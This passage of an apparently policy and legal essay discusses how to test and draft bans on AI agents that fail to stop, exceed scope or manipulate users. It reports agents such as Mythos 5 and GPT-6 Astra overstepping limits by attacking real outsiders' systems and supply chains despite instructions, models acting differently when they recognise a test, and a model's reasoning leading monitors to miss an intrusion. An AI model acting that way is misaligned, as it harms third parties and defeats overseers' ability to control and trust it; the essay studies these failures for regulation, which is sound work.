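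OpenAI's spokesperson also complained that the state had singled out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Given the intrusions at Anthropic and Meta, the complaint is fair, but it is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although hardly any tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

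## Testing whether a system stays under human control

Whether a developer was careless, or whether its model falls under a ban, often depends on what tests could have shown beforehand. A tester can examine the model's behavior without working out its goals. For example, if an accounting firm asks an agent to prepare one client's tax return, the tester can check whether the agent stops when told to, opens only that client's files, and accurately reports what it did.

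OpenAI has used similar criteria. Its head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users accurately what work it had done (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

### What a tester can observe

A tester can check whether an agent stops when told by interrupting it at random moments during long tasks and measuring how long it keeps working. Switching off the machines would not test this, because it stops the agent whether or not the agent complies.

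There is little published evidence on whether AI systems stop when told to. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report a fairly close test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in a simulation, just before it was due to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. They had edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add a section forbidding the attack and evidence that the stranger was a real person with no part in the test. The agent still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. A direct order from a user might also work better than a prohibition in the agent's summary.

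A tester can tell whether an agent stays within its scope only if someone has defined that scope. If an accounting firm never said which folders its agent may open, for example, the tester cannot call opening a particular folder a violation. She should therefore write down the boundary before the test run.

An assessor can check whether an agent reports truthfully by comparing its account with a record the agent cannot alter. If the agent reports that it stopped at three and the server recorded its activity until five, the report is false, whether the cause was deception or a bug.

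Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for any of these tests. When Järviniemi and colleagues added the evidence about the stranger but not the prohibition, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run where they let it continue. Of the seven models they compared, six often attacked in situations where the models themselves had said an attack would cause harm.

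### Capability and propensity as evidence

A ban on systems that can do something dangerous requires evidence that a system has that capability. A tester looks for this evidence by removing the system's filters, openly giving it the dangerous goal, and allowing plenty of time and money. One success shows that the system can do it under those conditions, but a failure proves much less because better tools or a bigger budget might have changed the result.

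On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, in which agents had to take over a protected part of a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed and regards the results as a minimum.

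This would be strong evidence under the British draft ban on superintelligence, which treats hacking without meaningful human direction as a precursor skill. It would be much weaker evidence that either model could defeat the police or the army. The simulated network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some standard protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

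The test also does not show whether the models would attack anyone unasked, because AISI had told them to. A ban on behaviour requires evidence of what a system tends to do, which a tester gets by giving it the kind of work it does in practice and counting how often it breaks the rule. The tester should leave the filters on for a product that customers use, but test without them if the ban also covers models that developers use internally without filters.

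A ban on systems "capable of" exceeding their authorised scope would probably cover every leading model. If the ban instead covers systems that "tend to" do so, the drafter has to specify how often and under what conditions.

### The British institute's results

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a capability test that accidentally produced evidence of propensity. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

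Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) and none of the other models' 44 runs. Counting runs is a better measure here than counting actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained attempt. But the runs were not fully independent, since one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

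Several conditions limit what these figures show. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes behaved the same way with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

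In September the institute published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested for this behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, an agent faced a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on an out-of-scope project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which is older still, never did so in a smaller set of runs.

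The researchers asked for scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour and ran GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the model would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, but it partly measures ability. Some runs ended because a model got stuck at an earlier stage, so a more skilful model would complete more attacks even if it attempted them no more often. A regulator enforcing a ban on behaviour should therefore count attempts as well as completed attacks.

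The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time in that test and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both rankings can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. A court that saw only one ranking could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

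Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often and added a sentence to the prompt saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In a negligence case, that drop would count against whoever wrote the vague prompt, since one sentence prevented most of the attacks. The four remaining attacks would count against the provider, because the model attacked despite a plain instruction.

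### What a clean record proves

Even a system that never fails in testing may fail often once millions of people use it. If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because a system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

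After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a system that people run a million times a day would fail about 10,000 times a day (see table).

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But if it were one in 100,000, a test of 300 runs would show no failures 99.7% of the time, and the system would still fail about ten times a day.

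The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A tester who runs 100 scenarios five times each would calculate a bound of 0.6% from 500 runs. But if the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, only 100 of those runs are independent, and the bound is 3%.

The tester must also notice the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic later found that its review of 141,000 test logs had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth intrusion, in addition to the three it had already reported.

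A clean test result also applies only to the model and conditions tested. In December 2025 AISI said that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, newer models attacked outsiders in one of AISI's tests.

Developers are unlikely to run three million long, realistic tests before a launch. A median run of AISI's hardest hacking test cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so three million runs would cost about $500 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and handling incidents well. It notes that Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only during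 monitored internal use that followed a 24-hour review. Staged release is also more practical than running three million tests before launch, because 30,000 clean runs with a few customers can justify a wider release. Those customers bear some of the risk, though, so the developer should start with tasks in which a failure would do little damage.

### Systems that recognise a test

These statistics are of little use if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, as in the European Commission's example of a model that deceives its evaluators. The change in behaviour can make the system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

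A model may behave better than usual if it concludes that it is being tested, and worse if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, because nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a belief that it was being tested partly explains the good results of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their main experiment. Souly and colleagues think that a belief that it was in a simulation may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports the opposite worry about GPT-6 Astra, that it may be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests.

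Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite some countermeasures.

A tester can get some idea of how much unrealistic scenarios distort the results by randomly varying how realistic the scenarios are. If a model attacks in 20% of the crude simulations and 5% of the realistic ones, the higher figure probably exaggerates the danger. If it attacks more often in the realistic ones, its good behaviour in the crude ones is weak evidence that it is safe.

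Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model has said it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports this recommendation. In one intrusion, the model repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. A provider should therefore not be able to dismiss a failed test merely by showing that the model had recognised it was being tested.

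### A disposition or an artefact

Some people attribute the incidents mainly to how the tests were set up. The blogger Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation" with the safety filters off. Anthropic took a similar view of its own intrusions in July, describing them as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that account and now attributes them to two faults in its models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. *AI Safety* (2026) goes further and argues that in many of these incidents the agents sensed they were doing something bad "but rationalized it".

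The best evidence that a model is disposed to behave a certain way comes from putting different models in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the most serious of AISI's July runs from partway through. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. If the set-up alone were responsible, the models should have behaved much more alike. However, the run had already gone wrong by the point where the replays began, so the 83% does not show how often Mythos 5 would attack in a run replayed from the beginning.

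The two explanations are compatible. An AI system can have a tendency to exceed its permitted scope that appears only in some conditions. How dangerous it is then depends on how often real work involves a hard task, repeated failure and an open route outside that scope. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for its own incidents, but the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had only been researching public spending.

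The dispute also affects who should be held liable. Much of the blame belongs to whoever ran the test if a faulty set-up explains an attack, but the provider bears more of it if other models behave well in the same set-up. A court can find both at fault without deciding whether the agent had any sense of wrongdoing.

### Logs, independent access and repeated trials

Logs are the most direct evidence of what an agent did, if the agent cannot edit them and somebody reads them. AISI ended its July test within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

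Many logs also contain the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. This text proves what the model wrote but is weaker evidence of why it acted. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its model's beliefs based on what the model said. In the company's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A court should generally give more weight to the record of an agent's actions than to its chain of thought.

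Independent access can reveal what a company has overlooked. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

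However, a company can refuse such access. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI's tests. A legislature that wants regulators to enforce a ban through testing should give them a right to access the model, its logs and the details of the test environment.

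Repeated trials show whether a single run was typical. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped attacking a real system as soon as it realised that the system was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in that run, it usually continued the attack. A regulator who read only the original log would have thought the model much safer than it was.

An investigator can also change one fact and run the model again to examine what caused an attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the company added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A claimant in a negligence case could use such a result to argue that clearer instructions would have prevented the harm. But the experiment requires the same version of the model and an accurate copy of its environment, so a developer that deletes either after an incident may destroy the best evidence about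 its cause.

Developers will want to cite their own tests as a defence when those tests found no serious problems. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, and the company admits that its tests did not indicate such severe problems. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has now added one and published the reason, so a developer that omits such a test will find it harder to argue that this kind of failure was unforeseeable.

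## Two sample clauses and the cases that test them

A drafter can find out what a ban covers by testing it on difficult cases before a court has to decide them. The two clauses in this section are invented for illustration.

> **Manipulation clause.** A provider must not supply an AI system whose behaviour in reasonably foreseeable use is likely to lead people, through false statements or hidden influence, to make decisions that they would not otherwise make and that cause or are likely to cause them serious harm.

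> **Control clause.** A deployer must not operate an AI agent that fails to stop when an authorised person tells it to, or that enters a computer system without the system owner's permission.

| Part | Manipulation clause | Control clause |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Providers | Deployers, including developers that run their own unreleased systems |
| Regulated act | Supplying a system, free or for money | Operating an agent |
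| Forbidden behaviour | False statements or hidden influence | Failing to stop; entering a system without permission |
| Fault standard | None, but the use must be reasonably foreseeable | None |
| Causal link | From the technique to a decision, and from the decision to harm | None |
| Harm threshold | Serious harm, actual or likely | None |
| Exceptions | None | None |
| Sanction | A fine and an order to withdraw the system | A fine and an order to stop the agent |

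Both clauses name who must obey, which many proposals fail to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) includes the rule that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", but the rule doesn't specify whether the developer, the company running the system or the user would be in breach. Tools that check compliance with the EU's AI Act have a similar weakness. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues entered six invented AI systems into eight online questionnaires. The 48 resulting reports often gave a risk level without establishing the user's legal role.

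### "Likely to" or "intended to"

If the manipulation clause said "intended to", it would miss systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. Attempts to turn Article 5 of the AI Act into computer code show how easily the distinction between intended and unintended manipulation gets lost.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, translated part of the article into a formal logic of obligations so that software could work out what follows from it. Their code bans a system that uses a subliminal technique, causes harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour, but it omits systems that only have that effect, which the Act also covers. The European Commission's 2021 draft also required intent, through the words "in order to", as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out. The software still worked as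 expected, proving that an example system was prohibited and finding a counterexample when Lawniczak and Benzmüller withheld some of the facts. Such software can check whether a conclusion follows from a rule, but not whether the rule matches the law.

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, made the opposite choice. They treat distortion only as a consequence, because providers rarely, if ever, state it as their purpose. Let T stand for a forbidden technique, P for the purpose of distorting decisions, E for that effect, and H for actual or likely harm. Leaving aside which techniques and harms each code recognises, the rules are:

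| Version | A system is prohibited if |
|---|---|
| Lawniczak and Benzmüller's code | T and P and H |
| Golpayegani and colleagues' code | T and E and H |
| Article 5(1)(a) | T and (P or E) and H |

When T and H are true, the two codes disagree if exactly one of P and E is true. The wellness chatbot from earlier sections distorted its users' decisions although nobody meant it to, so only Golpayegani and colleagues' rule would ban it. The manipulation clause follows their approach, so it does not prohibit a trader's attempt at manipulation if the attempt is unlikely to work. This seems acceptable because nobody is likely to get hurt.

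Vernie and Grabmair (2026) automated this kind of comparison in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They had nine language models translate ten EU provisions into logic, then used a solver to find the combinations of facts on which two translations gave different answers. Even translations with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases. The models' translations of Article 5 fell into two groups, which differed on whether it prohibits an AI system that categorises people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this question. The method is limited because it relied on a language model to match concepts across the translations, and Vernie and Grabmair could not measure how accurate the matching was. Their results still suggest that drafters should compare how clauses apply to specific cases as well as how they are worded.

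### "Behaviour" or "capability"

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing red lines for AI as largely qualitative or based on capability. For example, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the IDAIS international meetings on AI safety, proposes that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance.

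If the manipulation clause banned systems capable of manipulating people, it would cover ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that can explain diabetes treatment clearly can also explain it misleadingly. The European Union avoided this problem in its new bans on sexual images, which, according to Recital 12, should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Capability is also hard to establish, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that the limits of current model evaluations complicate capability thresholds. But if a clause refers to "behaviour" instead, a regulator has no case against a dangerous system until it misbehaves, whether in a test or in use.

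The control clause says "fails to stop" because a regulator needs only a reliable record of times to prove it, whereas "refuses to stop" would require proof of something like defiance. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the inner states that the same behaviour would indicate in a person. One example is Microsoft's explanation that long conversations could leave its Bing chatbot "confused". They suggest that such words direct attention to managing a troubled person and away from technical limits on a program's output, but they concede they cannot show that the wording changed what Microsoft did.

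The manipulation clause similarly refers to "hidden influence" because "manipulative techniques" would leave the main term undefined. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes using a system's incentive to influence people, its intent and its covertness to identify purposeful manipulation. A system has intent there if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The clause tests only for covertness because a regulator can check what users knew more easily than whether a model was planning.

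### "Harm" or "risk of harm"

Like the EU's ban, the manipulation clause covers likely harm only if it is serious, so that a regulator can act early without policing ordinary advertising. Somebody still has to decide what counts as serious, and writing the rule as software can hide that decision. Golpayegani and colleagues reduce the Article 5 bans to seven questions, such as what the system is for, what data it processes and what harm it may cause, and they accept that only a risk assessment can answer the last one. But their code for the manipulation ban requires "extremely high" severity, while the Act requires "significant" harm, so the code might clear a chatbot that tricks people out of a month's wages.

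The control clause doesn't require harm. If an agent ignores a stop command while sorting photographs, the damage is trivial, but its deployer now knows that it can't count on stopping the agent. Leaving out harm also makes a breach easier to prove. One objection is that a company could be fined when nobody was hurt, and the cases below show when that is unfair.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. A ban on "power-seeking" has a large grey area because an agent may acquire more computing power just to finish its task. The grey area is smaller for a ban on unapproved self-replication. The World Economic Forum adds that a violation should be obviously unacceptable and that a rule should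 apply consistently across contexts and countries, but admits that some of its examples do not fully meet these criteria.

### Accurate and very persuasive health advice

Suppose a chatbot encourages people with high blood pressure to take the tablets their doctors prescribed. It makes true statements, gives its sources and mentions the side effects, and it convinces twice as many people as a leaflet does. A few patients in every thousand suffer a serious side effect.

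Nobody breaches the manipulation clause in this case. The chatbot changes people's decisions, and the tablets will probably cause some of them serious harm, but the chatbot makes no false statements and hides nothing. A regulator could confirm this by having doctors review a sample of transcripts. Permitting the chatbot is the right result, since the tablets prevent far more harm than they cause.

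A rule based only on persuasive power might have banned this chatbot. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes an expert meeting in London that discussed prohibiting systems with "superhuman persuasion" based on psychological profiling or behavioural targeting. That prohibition could cover the chatbot if the chatbot tailored its arguments to each patient. Participants also identified a better criterion, hidden loyalty, meaning that a system secretly serves its provider or deployer at the user's expense.

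Suppose the chatbot recommends one brand of tablet. Its statements about the brand are true, but it never mentions that an older drug works as well and has fewer side effects. If the manufacturer secretly pays for the recommendation, the clause covers this as hidden influence, and payment records could prove it.

The clause probably doesn't cover the chatbot if nobody pays and it has merely learned that users give higher ratings to confident, one-sided answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the EU's manipulation ban is also highly likely to miss answers that are accurate but misleading. Its argument depends partly on the view that the ban requires intent, which the European Commission rejects. The sample clause does have this gap, which is hard to defend because a patient who suffers an avoidable side effect is harmed just as much if the statements that misled her were true.

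### A test environment left open

Suppose a security company lets an agent practise hacking on twenty of the company's own machines. A technician forgets to close an internet connection, and the agent, searching for a password file, breaks into a university's server.

The security company is liable under the control clause. The university's logs show the intrusion, and the company's logs show which agent was responsible. The regulator does not have to prove that anybody intended the break-in, which a prosecutor would have to do under most computer-crime law. It also does not have to find out whether the agent believed the server was part of the exercise.

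The clause needs no exception for tests, because an agent can be tested on practice machines whose owner has agreed to the attacks. The European Union's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material does allow for legitimate red-teaming, since a tester may have to find out whether a system produces the forbidden material.

Holding the company responsible is fair because it chose to run a hacking agent and could have checked the connection. The clause would also hold the company responsible if it had closed every known route and the agent had escaped through an undiscovered flaw, which would be less fair. The clause also applies too late. The open connection was dangerous as soon as the exercise began, but the company was not in breach until the agent entered the server.

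### A stop command that fails

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. A manager notices that it is buying far too many gloves and presses the stop button. The command gets stuck behind thousands of other messages, and the agent keeps ordering for forty minutes.

The times of the stop command and the last order prove that the hospital breached the control clause, although the message log also shows that the command never reached the agent.

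This is a loss of control, though some people would call it an ordinary bug, because the manager could not stop the agent, whatever the cause. If the clause excluded software faults, deployers would routinely blame one, and the regulator would have to prove that the agent had learned to ignore commands. EU law already disregards the cause in its related definition of a "safety component", which includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers health and safety.

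Fining the hospital is still hard to justify. It didn't write the software and may have had no warning of the fault. The provider, which could have prevented the fault, is not in breach because the clause binds only deployers. A fine would make more sense if the hospital had seen the button fail the week before and carried on using the agent.

### An altered open model

Suppose a company trains a language model not to pressure people about money and publishes it for anyone to download. A stranger retrains the model to frighten pensioners into moving their savings to a worthless fund, and offers it online as a free financial adviser.

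The manipulation clause applies to the stranger, who became a provider by supplying the altered system under his own name. A regulator can show that his retraining caused the behaviour by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers. The regulator doesn't need the company's help, because the original model is public.

The clause may also apply to the company. People often download open models to retrain them, so a court could treat retraining as reasonably foreseeable use, and among thousands of users somebody will probably do it for a bad purpose. This reading would make almost any open release unlawful, however careful the company had been. The company doesn't become responsible for what the stranger did just because a regulator can't find him, though the regulator might be tempted to read the clause that way.

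The answer is clearer under the control clause. If the stranger retrains an open agent to ignore stop commands and runs it himself, he, not the company, is the deployer.

### The revised clauses and their costs

> **Manipulation clause, revised.** A provider must not supply an AI system whose behaviour in reasonably foreseeable use is likely to lead people, through false or misleading information or hidden influence, into decisions that they would not otherwise take and that cause, or are likely to cause, them serious harm. Accurate information is misleading if it leaves out facts that would probably have changed the decision. A provider is not responsible for behaviour that appears only after someone else has significantly modified the system.

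This version covers the chatbot that never mentions the older drug. It has a precedent in EU consumer law, which can treat factually correct information as misleading. But a regulator must now decide what an answer should have contained. It could show the missing facts to a random half of a group of patients and see whether that half decides differently, but doctors may still disagree about which facts belong in the answer. Providers may also protect themselves by adding long warnings, which could make good advice less persuasive.

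The last sentence of the clause protects the company that published the open model. It borrows the idea of a "significant" modification from the EU's safeguards test, but neither Article 5(1a) nor recital 12 defines the term. A hobbyist may be able to remove some models' safeguards in an afternoon, and if that counts as significant, the clause protects providers whose safeguards are weak. The EU also expects providers to correct reported ways around their safeguards, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. A company can make those corrections in its next open model but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

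> **Control clause, revised.** A deployer must not operate an AI agent in a test environment before checking that every known route out is closed. The deployer must not operate the agent anywhere else until the agent has passed the regulator's tests of whether it stops on command and stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. After any failure, the deployer must shut the agent down, and may restart it only after correcting the cause and repeating the relevant checks and tests.

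The security company now breaches the clause when it starts the exercise without checking the connection, even if the agent never finds the connection. The hospital does not breach the clause when the stop button first fails, provided the agent had passed its tests, but it does if it restarts the agent without a repair.

The main drawback is that an agent can break into a university without anyone breaching the ban, provided its deployer made the required checks. The university would then have to sue for negligence, and might lose. The ban is now much more like a duty to manage a risk, such as the proposed American duty to keep a working off switch.

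The revision also makes compliance depend entirely on the tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that inspectors should be able to verify compliance with a rule if it concerns measurable properties of models, data and code. A regulator might, for instance, require an agent to stop within ten seconds in all of 300 trials. But a participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. He was talking about self-improving AI, but the warning also applies here. An agent that meets the ten-second limit could still delete a database, which can take only nine seconds. Even 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, and an agent that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested.

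A stricter clause could require proof that an agent will stay under control. The post on the OECD's site favours putting this burden on developers, even if nobody yet knows how to meet it, and compares it to the proof of safety that nuclear operators must provide. The post acknowledges that developers of many current systems based on language models probably could not meet the requirement. Keeping those systems off the market may be justified if it prevents a catastrophe, but adding the requirement to the control clause would probably ban most agents, including the one that orders gloves.

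Leaving the details of the tests to a regulator also has drawbacks. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says that companies' own limits are often vague enough to reinterpret when a more powerful model arrives. It therefore calls for legislation to include a way to update the technical definitions. The revised clause does this, but a hospital could no longer tell from the statute alone whether its agent was lawful, and a regulator under pressure could weaken the ban by making the tests easier to pass.
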